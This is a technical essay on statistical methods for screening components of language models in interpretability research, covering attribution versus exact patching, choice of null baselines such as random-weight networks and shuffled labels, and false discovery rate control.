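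The overlap is the most relevant figure for a screen. The cheap list missed one of the true top 20 heads and five of the true top 50. But overlap doesn't measure how far below the cut-off a missing head ranked. Pinier and colleagues also computed both scores on the same trials, so sampling noise pushed both in the same direction. The overlap with the top heads over all possible prompts would probably be lower. They acknowledge that checking the cheap score on one model doesn't establish its accuracy on the 16 others where they used it.

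Even an exact score is exact only for one intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways of making the second prompt for a task in which GPT-2 must continue "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. One replaces the relevant tokens with similar ones, and the other adds random noise to their vectors. Patching with each picked out mostly different heads. Agreement between a gradient score and direct patching therefore supports only claims about the intervention that both used.

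### Cheap scores that failed a causal test

Some screens rank components by an easily measured property that might correlate with importance, without trying to approximate an intervention. Pinier and colleagues scored heads by how closely their outputs resembled brain recordings of people solving the same puzzles. Across 17 models, this score had almost no rank correlation with the patching score (0.017 on average).

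Many of the most brain-like heads attended to the symbol that appears only once in the pattern, which is also where people tended to look. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fitted this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. A researcher who picked these heads and explained them from their attention could have written a convincing account of heads that contribute little to the task.

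*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) checks such proposals with a "closure test". Xu ablates the proposed group of heads and compares the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. The group passes if ablating it raises the loss (the negative log-probability of the right token) and lowers both accuracy and the right token's logit, each by clearly more than ablating the random groups does.

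The groups came from clustering heads whose attention tends to be sharply focused on the same examples. Xu tested four groups in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, and all four passed, one of them weakly. In the clearest case, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%.

The method failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. On natural text, the clusters were at first unrelated to the known head types. Xu then split the 2,000 examples into four sets by which blocks the model had used and clustered the heads again within each set. In the best set, the clusters matched the head types 3.05 standard deviations better than in random splits of the same examples. The comparison accounts for choosing the best of four sets, because Xu did the same in each random split.

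Xu then ablated a group of 22 heads from this set. The loss fell by 0.65 nats on the examples where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 nats on the rest, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for random groups. The clustering signal was probably real, but it was evidence that the heads behave alike, which they can do without helping the model.

Xu also tested attention pattern and participation ratio, the two measures used in the three-step recipe for induction heads, at different points in training. At one checkpoint, heads that attend to the preceding token scored high on both, yet ablating them did no special damage. In two models, heads that attend to the first token became necessary about two billion training tokens before their attention pattern appeared. Screening by attention pattern would have selected heads that were not especially important in the first case and missed necessary heads in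 the second.

A patching score can also mislead if it records only whether the answer changed. *Ghost Heads Across Training* describes heads in OLMo-3-7B that often restore the model's top answer when patched but have almost no effect on its overall output probabilities. This could happen when two answers are nearly tied. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31%, a tiny change is enough to reverse their order. The number of these "ghost heads" peaked each time the training objective changed and then declined, and they also appeared in three model families. A screen that uses probabilities or logits would correctly give such heads low scores.

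### Putting a limit on what the screen missed

Patching the top-scoring components directly reveals most false positives, but it doesn't find components that scored too low. In *AtP*, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace the misses of attribution patching to two main causes. One is saturation, as on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

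The other cause is cancellation, which happens when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute results. Blocking the layer that causes the cancellation gives the component a larger score, which raises its average. The problem is milder when scores are averaged over many prompts, because the two effects rarely cancel on all of them.

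These fixes can't rule out further misses, so Kramár and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the size of any that remain. They set aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in their demonstration) and patch random subsets of the others. For each component, they take the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If the effects of components patched together roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect. Each run contributes to the estimates for all the remaining components.

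The next step reverses the usual test by taking as its null hypothesis that a component's effect is at least θ. A small p-value is then evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. To claim that no remaining component reaches θ, the researcher needs a small p-value for every one of them, so it is enough to check the largest. The upper limit is the smallest θ for which the largest p-value is small enough.

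The limit is useful only if the estimates are precise. Suppose 1,000 rejected heads all have zero effect. The largest of their estimates in absolute value will be about 3.4 standard errors from zero, and 95% confidence adds 1.6, so the limit is about 5 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.07 nats, that is 0.35 nats, well above the 0.20 cut-off. To rule out any missed effect above 0.10 nats, the researcher would need a standard error of 0.02 nats.

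### Auditing a random sample of rejected components

A random audit answers a different question: how many components of a given size did the screen miss? The researcher draws some of the rejected components at random, patches each one directly, and scales up the result. The sample needn't be uniform, provided the researcher knows the probability πᵢ of drawing each component. Each sampled component then gets a weight of 1/πᵢ, because it stands for that many others, and the estimated total is

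T = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

summed over the sample. For a count, yᵢ is 1 if the component's effect is large enough to matter and 0 if not.

Suppose a gradient screen keeps 200 of 100,000 SAE features. Of the rejected features, 1,800 scored just below the cut-off and 98,000 scored lower. The researcher patches one in 10 of the near misses (180) and one in 200 of the others (490), using enough prompts to make noise negligible. Nine of the near misses and one of the others have effects large enough to matter. Weighting each by the inverse of its sampling rate gives an estimate of 9 × 10 + 1 × 200 = 290 missed features. Applying the unweighted rate of 10 in 670 to all 99,800 rejected features would have given about 1,490, because the sample overrepresents near misses, which have large effects more often.

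The estimate of 290 is rough because a single feature accounts for 200 of it. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed among the 98,000 runs from about 5 to about 1,100. If the audit had found none there, the true number could still have been as high as 600. Even so, the audit required exact measurements of 670 features instead of 100,000, and it estimates an error that most studies don't measure.

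### Combining many cheap scores with a few exact ones

The audit can be made more precise by using the cheap scores as well. If the aim is to estimate the total effect of all components, the researcher can add up the cheap scores gᵢ and use the random sample only to estimate their total error:

total = Σ gᵢ (all components) + Σ (Δᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ (sample).

This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many predictions with a few true measurements. The estimate is correct on average over random samples however bad the cheap scores are, but worse scores make it less precise. If the exact effects have a standard deviation of 0.10 across components and the errors of the cheap scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, one exact measurement with the correction gives as much precision as about 11 without it. The gain is smaller if a few components account for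 most of the error, as in GPT-2, because a small random sample will usually miss them.

Zhang and colleagues use a related method, Guided-AP, to correct the scores of individual components. For each prompt and layer, they make 256 exact measurements. They spread 64 of these at random across the whole range of cheap scores and use the other 192 on the highest scorers. They then add the median error of the 64 to the cheap score of every component they haven't measured. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same compute to measure only the top scorers.

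They also tried estimating the correction from the top scorers. This increased the error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on the names task in Gemma, because the errors of selected components don't represent those of the rest. Patching only the top scorers therefore reveals little about how accurate the score is for the components that were screened out.

Guided-AP improves the estimates of effect sizes more than it improves the choice of which components to select. It adds the same number to every unmeasured score, which leaves their order unchanged, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

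Zhang and colleagues also estimated a separate correction for each head from exact measurements on 50 earlier prompts. These corrections cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual sentences but increased it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured each head only on prompts where its cheap score was high, and they suggest that the score's errors on those prompts differed from its errors on others. Choosing which heads and prompts to measure at random, with known probabilities, would remove this bias.

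## Deciding what a component has to beat

Whether a winner is a false discovery depends on the null hypothesis, even when its effect is measured accurately. Suppose a researcher knows, from a very large number of prompts, that patching a head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.02 nats. The head is a true discovery if the null is that it has no effect, but a false one if the null includes effects too small to matter and 0.02 nats is that small. It is also a false discovery if the claim is that the head stands out in its layer, but most heads there have effects just as large.

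### An effect of exactly zero

In the 1,024-head example, 1,000 heads have a true effect of exactly zero. Some components in real models do too. An SAE feature that never activates has no effect, and neither does patching a head at a token before the two prompts first differ, because the head's activation there is the same on both prompts. Other exact zeros should be rare. Each head adds to a vector that every later layer takes as input, so changing the head's output nearly always changes the final probabilities slightly. The average effect would be zero only if these changes cancelled exactly across prompts.

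Suppose instead that the 1,000 heads have tiny effects, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 nats. The share of effects that differ significantly from zero then depends on the number of prompts.

| Prompts | Share of the 1,000 weak heads with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 40,000 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% |

With 100 prompts, the share of heads that test as significant is close to the 5% expected if no head had an effect. With 40,000, the number of sentences that Mueller and colleagues generated for the Mary-and-John task, most heads are significant. Stricter error control slows this growth but can't stop it, because the heads' effects really do differ from zero. Testing against zero is still useful with few prompts, when it removes heads whose scores could easily be noise.

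### A smallest effect worth reporting

Under a minimum-effect null, the true effect μ is no larger than some value δ in either direction (|μ| ≤ δ). To reject it at the 5% level, the score has to exceed δ by about 1.645 standard errors. If δ is 0.10 nats, a fall of about 10% in the probability of the right answer, a head tested on 100 prompts needs a score of 0.215. A head that scores 0.20 has a p-value of 0.004 against a null of zero effect but 0.08 against this null.

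Extra prompts now make the list more accurate instead of longer. With 40,000 prompts, the required score falls to 0.106, and none of the 1,000 weak heads would reach it. About 15 of the 24 working heads have true effects above 0.10, and about 14 of those would reach it.

Researchers have to choose the threshold δ themselves, because statistics can't supply it. They might use the smallest change that would alter the model's answers, or the amount by which effects typically differ between templates. They have to choose δ before running the screen, since otherwise it is easy to lower it until a favoured head passes. Each δ applies to only one output measure and one intervention. A head that fails the test may still matter. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may have almost no effect, though removing both would destroy the behaviour.

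### How geneticists handle many small effects

A trait such as height is polygenic, meaning that thousands of genetic variants influence it, most of them very slightly. In a large scan of a polygenic trait, test statistics across the whole genome are higher than chance would produce. Confounding also raises them. For example, if a sample mixes two populations, one of them taller because of its diet, any variant more common in the taller population will be associated with height.

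Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, proposed a correction for confounding. The geneticist squares each variant's z-score (its estimate divided by its standard error), takes the median of the squares and divides it by 0.455, the median expected by chance. The result, λ, measures how much the squared z-scores are inflated, and dividing each of them by λ removes the inflation. This assumes that most variants have no effect, so that the median reflects only confounding. For a polygenic trait, the small real effects also raise the median, so the correction removes real signal. With the weak heads described above, λ would be about 1.1 with 100 prompts and about 35 with 40,000, even with no confounding.

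LD score regression tries to separate the two causes. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so each variant's statistic also picks up the effects of its neighbours. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* defines a variant's LD score as the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. A variant with a high score is more likely to be correlated with one that affects the trait. Confounding from mixed populations should be unrelated to the score. Geneticists therefore fit

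E[z²] = 1 + c + b · (LD score),

where b reflects small real effects and c reflects confounding. They found that real effects explain most of the inflation. The method depends on confounding raising all variants' statistics equally, which *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* treats as an argument that needs checking.

The diagnosis applies to language models better than the regression does. Suppose 40,000 prompts come from 20 templates, and each head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats but averages zero over all possible templates. A researcher who treats the prompts as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.0035 nats, but the correct value is about 0.012. λ will then be about 11, even though no head has a true effect. Calculating the standard error from the 20 template averages fixes this directly.

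LD score regression has no obvious counterpart for patching, because a patched head's score doesn't include the effects of other heads that merely tend to be active at the same time. But researchers can write new templates far more easily than geneticists can recruit new populations. They can estimate every head's effect on two separate sets of templates, multiply each head's two estimates, and average the products across heads. Chance differences between templates average out, while real effects with a standard deviation of 0.02 contribute 0.02², or 0.0004, to the average.

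Dividing by λ can also serve a purpose that geneticists didn't intend. With 40,000 prompts and a λ of 35, a head needs a score of about 0.04 nats to be significant, which is twice the standard deviation of the weak heads' effects. In practice, the test now compares each head with the typical head. That wastes information if the aim is to find every real effect, but it suits a researcher who wants to know which heads stand out.

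### The dead salmon and the random network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. In 16 of the scan's 8,064 small volumes, the signal was significantly associated with the photographs at p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce about eight if the volumes were independent. None were significant after a correction for the number of tests, even at a very lenient threshold.

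*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random values. The random model processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and several summary directions of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

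Multiple-testing correction should remove the weak correlations, but it doesn't address the probe's success. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so their activations still carry information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" predict sentiment. More reviews would make it more certain that the probe beats guessing, but they wouldn't show that the model had learned to represent sentiment. The paper therefore argues that correction removes only the easy cases. In the hard cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

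The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error comes from noise in the data, or from leaving out a correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as can happen with circuits.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher reports a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model computes the concept.

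Standard statistical methods handle estimation error, and comparison with a suitable null network exposes many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest problem.

To compare a trained model with random ones, the paper applies the same analysis to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

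With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its later layers had a growing advantage over the random networks, and a probe measures only how easily a simple classifier can read the information.

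Choosing a null includes deciding how much of the model to randomise. To test whether Pythia 160M represents the location of places, the paper compared the trained model with a version that kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that. If the paper had used a fully random network instead, it would have attributed information already in the word vectors to the layers.

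### SAE features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, based on the texts that activate each feature. The researchers scored each description by how well a language model could use it to pick out the tokens on which the feature is active.

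In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Consistent token vectors seem to be enough to produce many easily described features. In the smallest models, though, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

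Features in random models were typically active on one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that the description scores are inadequate, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. A description such as "active on the word *bank*" may be accurate in either model, but it becomes misleading if the researcher presents the feature as something the model learned.

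Later tests show that the result depends on the score:

- *SAEBench* (2025) found only a small advantage for the trained model on automatic descriptions, but a large one on detecting concepts with a few features. On a test of whether removing features affects only the intended concept, the random model scored higher. The benchmark's scores were designed to compare SAEs on the same model, so comparisons between models are hard to interpret.
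- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high description scores from a random GPT-2, but its features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different starting point.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in the raw activations of three untrained models, without an SAE. It found none in two of them and 11 in the third, though it tried only one set of random weights for each.
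- *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs on an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One common score hardly changed, and another was higher for the untrained SAE.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their baselines came close to full SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and fact editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline that matched full SAEs on editing was only partly random, because its directions could move from their random starting points until the cosine similarity fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room to learn. With fixed directions, editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the full SAE.

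In one setting, completely fixed directions matched the full SAE at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70 using the single best feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance. So a researcher who screens an SAE for the feature that best tracks sentiment should compare it with the best feature, not an average one, in a random dictionary of the same size.

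A model with random weights is a poor null for most patching scores. It can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, so its heads have no behaviour to support, and outscoring them is weak evidence that a component matters.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling keeps the model and its activations but assigns the labels at random, for example by mixing up which reviews are labeled positive. If a feature's score is no higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, the score is no evidence that the feature tracks sentiment. The comparison is misleading when shuffling destroys more than the relationship being tested.

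*PhysSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) gives an example from small networks trained to solve physics equations. The researchers looked for SAE features that follow 25 physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave. All 25 passed a shuffling test easily. They then compared the networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. Only 13 quantities had a feature that beat this null, and 16 had a probe that did. Physical quantities vary smoothly in space and time, as do the activations of almost any network, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Text has a similar problem because neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. Shuffling labels between whole documents, rather than between single tokens, preserves this similarity.

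Null networks can also be too hard to beat. Patil and colleagues' network for the heat equation was accurate to 0.1%, yet none of its SAE features beat the null. The solution the network had to learn is a smooth bump that any network can represent, so the comparison couldn't show what training had added.

Some claims need both a shuffled null and an untrained-network null. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proposes a formula for how an image model fills in missing pixels from similar patches in its training data. The paper used shuffling to test whether the match with particular patches mattered, and untrained networks to test whether the architecture alone would give a good fit. The formula's fit to the trained model was far better than the fit under either null.

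### Matched components and partly trained models

Comparing a winner with random components from the same model tests whether the winner is unusual. The random components should match it in any property that could by itself produce a high score. A feature that is active on many tokens has more chances to change the output than a rare one, so a fair comparison uses features with a similar activation rate. For attention heads, researchers often use other heads from the same layer.

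Patil and colleagues matched features by how much removing them changed the network's output, then measured where the change occurred. For features aligned with a physical quantity, 48% to 49% of the change fell in the fifth of the space where that quantity was largest, compared with 21% to 26% for the matched features. In one example the figures were 94% and 74%, so the 94% would look much more impressive without the control. Because the features were matched on total effect, this comparison can show whether the effect is in the expected place, but not whether it is unusually large.

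Matched comparisons have two common weaknesses. If a layer has many working heads, a random sample of its heads will include some of them, which makes the selected head stand out less. Using only a few controls also gives weak evidence about a single component. With ten controls, the smallest possible p-value from the formula above is 1/11, or about 0.09.

A partly trained checkpoint is a null for claims about when a component developed. If a feature was equally strong before the model could do a task, learning the task didn't create it. A stronger effect at the end of training is harder to interpret, because the whole model has improved and the same head may now do something different. The result of the comparison also depends on which score is used, since Xu found heads that became necessary before their characteristic attention pattern appeared.

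Comparing models with equal amounts of training on different material is a better way to test whether a component depends on what the model learned. In Patil and colleagues' network for the Burgers equation, which describes shock waves, a probe explained 66% of the variation in one term of the equation, compared with less than 8% in 95% of the null networks. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) applies the same principle to models trained on stories or on code, and uses random-weight models only to measure what training adds. Training a second version of a large language model would usually cost too much.

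### Matching the null to the claim

The researcher should first write down the claim they intend to make, then build a null in which that claim is false and as much else as possible stays the same.

| Sentence | What the component has to beat |
|---|---|
| "Patching this head changes the output." | An effect of exactly zero |
| "This head matters for the task." | A minimum effect chosen before the screen |
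| "This feature tracks sentiment." | The same feature with labels shuffled between whole documents |
| "This head matters more than its peers." | Random heads matched for layer and size |
| "Training produced this feature." | The best feature from the same screen on a random-weight model |
| "This head developed as the model learned the task." | The same head at a checkpoint from before the model could do the task |

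If the screen picked the component as the best of many, the null has to include that choice, which means repeating the whole screen on each shuffled dataset or random network. A sentence that makes two claims needs a null for each. For example, "Training produced a feature that matters for the task" requires a comparison with random-weight models to test whether training produced the feature, and a minimum effect to test whether the feature matters.

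## Controlling false discoveries with p-values

In the 1,024-head example, about 50 of the 1,000 null heads would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and researchers who ignore this can mistake them for real effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of one way to score SAE features, reports that two of its 30-odd tests had p-values below 0.05 before correction, about as many as chance alone would produce. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

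### From per-prompt effects to a p-value

Exact patching gives one effect per prompt for each head. For a t-test, the researcher divides the average effect by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s/√n),

where d̄ is the average over n prompts and s is the standard deviation across them. If the true effect is zero, t follows a curve close to the bell curve but with slightly heavier tails, and the p-value is the share of that curve to the right of t. In the example, a head that scores 0.25 on 100 prompts has a t of 3.57 and a p-value of about 0.0003. The bell curve itself gives 0.0002, which is close enough for the calculations below. To test against a minimum effect δ, the researcher subtracts δ from d̄ first.

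A sign-flip test assumes that if a head has no effect, a rise of a given size on a prompt is as likely as an equal fall. It doesn't need the bell curve. The researcher gives each prompt's effect a random plus or minus sign, averages the results, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the number of these averages at least as high as the real one, divided by the total number of averages, with one added to both counts as in the comparison with random networks.

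Ignoring the correlation between prompts that share a template can make p-values too small. If the 100 prompts come from 10 templates, and the effects of prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.117 nats instead of 0.07, and the p-value of the head that scores 0.25 rises from 0.0003 to about 0.03. The t-test should therefore use the 10 template averages, and a sign-flip test should flip the signs of all effects from the same template together.

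Both tests need exact effects, because approximation error in attribution patching can give a null head a very small p-value.

### Any error, or a share of errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads, this gives a p-value limit of 0.000049, which a head meets if it scores at least about 0.27 nats. On average, 2.4 heads pass, and only one study in 20 has a null head among them.

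Genome-wide significance is a rule of this kind. The limit of 5 in 100 million is 0.05 divided by a million, which is roughly the number of independent common variants in the human genome. Geneticists use the same limit when they test ten million variants, because many of those are strongly correlated with their neighbours. A strict limit suits genetics because laboratory follow-up is slow and one real effect can make dozens of neighbouring variants significant. If geneticists counted each neighbour as a discovery, the share of false discoveries would look too low.

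Interpretability researchers shouldn't copy the geneticists' p-value limit. Applied to 1,024 heads, it would require a score of 0.37 nats and keep about one head. For the 2.1 million SAE features that OpenAI screened, a Bonferroni limit would be 2.4 in 100 million, slightly stricter than the geneticists'.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of discoveries that are null components, averaged over repeated studies. The share counts as zero when a study makes no discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed it partly for screening, such as testing chemicals that might become drugs. A few false leads do little harm in screening because a second phase of testing will catch them, but too many would overload that phase.

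FDR control therefore suits a screen whose selected components the researcher will measure again, while family-wise control suits a final claim about named components, which a single error would make false. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for SAE features in GPT-2 small whose activity differs when the model fails the task with Mary and John. It tests 24,576 features with Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. The stated reason is that a person then reads each significant feature's description. That seems sensible if reading is the last check, because most features have a plausible description whether or not they matter, so reading would rarely reveal a false discovery.

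### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

To control the FDR at a level q among m components, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with the limit kq/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Declare the components ranked 1 to k discoveries, including any that missed their own limits.

Here is a typical set of winners from the 1,024-head example, with q at 10%:

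| Rank | Score (nats) | p-value | Limit | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | below 0.00001 | 0.00010 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.33 | below 0.00001 | 0.00020 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.00003 | 0.00029 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.00018 | 0.00039 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.00084 | 0.00049 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.00135 | 0.00059 | 0.23 |

The fourth head is the last to meet its limit, so the procedure keeps four heads. Bonferroni would keep three.

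The cut-off varies from one sample of prompts to another, but it is typically about 0.24 nats. Three or four heads pass, and on average 0.3 of them are null. At a cut-off of 0.20 nats, about six pass, and on average two are null. The higher cut-off therefore removes nearly two null heads and about one working head. The 10% FDR is an average across lists, not the share of null heads in each one. Roughly three lists in four contain no null head, and most of the others contain one.

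The cut-off of 0.20 corresponds to an FDR of about 35%. That may be acceptable if measuring six heads again takes little compute, but not if the researcher plans to spend a week explaining each one.

The limit for each component depends on how many others pass. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells, reports that 63 of its 95 tests passed the procedure at 5%. The limit is then 63 × 0.05/95, or 0.033, hardly stricter than the uncorrected limit of 0.05. Adding tests that are sure to succeed makes it easier for doubtful ones to pass, so researchers should decide which tests belong together before they see any results.

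The limits also determine how many sign flips and templates a study needs. With B random flips, the p-value can't be below 1/(B + 1), so for a single head among 1,024 to pass at 10%, the study needs at least 10,239 flips. Ten templates allow only 1,024 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024, and no head can pass unless at least ten heads reach that value. Fourteen templates allow enough patterns for one head to pass alone.

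### Estimating the share of null components

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, run at a target level q, holds the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below π₀q, where π₀ is the share of components with no effect. If every component has an effect, π₀ is 0 and no discovery can be false. If π₀ is 0.4, a researcher who sets q to 10% has an FDR of at most 4%, and misses more real effects than a 10% FDR requires.

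The statistician John Storey's method estimates π₀ and loosens the limits to match. The p-values of null components are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of components with real effects cluster near 0. Most large p-values therefore come from null components. As *Bon-EV*, a paper on a related procedure, explains, the estimate is

π̂₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m),

where λ is a value such as 0.5. A component's q-value is the lowest FDR at which it would count as a discovery. For the component ranked k, this is π̂₀ · m · p/k, or the same quantity for a lower-ranked component if that is smaller.

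In the 1,024-head example, nearly all heads are null, so π̂₀ is about 1 and the method gains nothing. The table's q-values therefore use π̂₀ = 1. The fifth head's q-value of 0.17 estimates the share of nulls among all five listed heads. The probability that the fifth head itself is null is higher, because it is the weakest of the five. A local false discovery rate estimates that probability for a single head.

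### Heads measured on the same prompts

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes independent tests. Tests of heads measured on the same prompts are not independent, because a prompt on which the model's answer is easily disturbed can produce large effects for many heads at once.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score for one null component must never make high scores for the others less likely. With normal errors and one-sided tests, the condition holds if no null head's error is negatively correlated with any other head's. Some heads may fail this condition, for example if one raises the right answer on prompts where another lowers it.

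For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 1,024 heads the sum is 7.5, so control at 10% means running the ordinary procedure at 1.3%. The typical cut-off rises to 0.28 nats, and only about two heads pass. For a million features, the sum is 14.4. The correction is large, and the patterns of dependence it guards against may be rare in practice, so the ordinary procedure is usually a reasonable choice for a screen.

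Even when dependence leaves the average error unchanged, it makes single studies less reliable. Suppose the scores of any two null heads have a correlation of 0.2 because of shared noise. If that noise is two standard deviations above its mean, about 2.3 null heads will exceed 0.24 nats, compared with an average of 0.3 across studies. If it is one standard deviation below its mean, almost none will. A researcher may therefore get several false discoveries at once.

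Storey's estimate is more sensitive to shared noise. When the shared noise is one standard deviation above its mean, only 31% of null heads have p-values above 0.5, and π̂₀ falls to about 0.6, although 98% of the heads are null. At two standard deviations, it falls to about 0.3. The method therefore loosens its limits in the very studies that already have too many null heads near the top. *Multi-species data integration and gene ranking enrich significant results*, which reports a genome-wide association study of alcoholism, uses q-values partly because they are relatively robust to correlated tests. That robustness is more plausible in genetics, where a variant is correlated mainly with its neighbours, than in a model where all the heads share the same prompts.

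A permutation test can take the correlations into account. The researcher applies the same random signs to every head and records the highest score. After many repetitions, the researcher sets the cut-off at the score that this maximum exceeds only 5% of the time. The Westfall-Young method, which works this way, controls the family-wise error rate. Its cut-off is usually lower than Bonferroni's when heads are strongly correlated, because correlated heads behave like fewer separate tests.

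### When a screen may shorten the list

Using the same scores to discard weak components and then to test the rest can push the share of false discoveries far above the target. Discarding is tempting because a shorter list needs a milder correction. Suppose a researcher drops every head that scores below 0.10 nats, leaving about 84, of which 77 are null. The researcher then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% on those 84, using the same scores. Every remaining head has a p-value below 0.077, and the procedure's limit for the largest of the 84 p-values is 0.10. All 84 therefore become discoveries, and the actual share of null heads among them is 91%.

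Correcting only for the surviving heads fails because the screen has already removed the null heads with large p-values. The procedure relies on the p-values of null heads being spread evenly between 0 and 1, but here they all fall below 0.077. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, state that, in general, the correction is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove null components whatever their p-values.

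Screening by attribution patching and then testing the survivors by exact patching on the same prompts has a similar flaw, because the chance choice of prompts raises both scores together. The researcher can avoid this in two ways. One is to correct for all 1,024 heads, giving each untested head a p-value of 1, which saves compute but doesn't loosen the limits. The other is to test the survivors on fresh prompts and correct only for them. With 84 survivors and 100 fresh prompts, the cut-off would be about 0.18, and on average nearly five heads would pass, including 0.4 null heads.

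*Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010) describes when a filter can use the same data as the test. The filter's value must be independent of the p-value for null components, but the two should be related for components with real effects. Otherwise, the filter is as likely to discard a component with a real effect as a null one.

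Suppose a researcher tests whether SAE features are more active on positive reviews than on negative ones. The researcher first drops features with little activity over all the reviews, ignoring the labels, then calculates p-values for the rest by shuffling the labels. Shuffling doesn't change a feature's overall activity, so the p-values of null features with any given level of overall activity are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. Correcting for only the remaining features is therefore valid.

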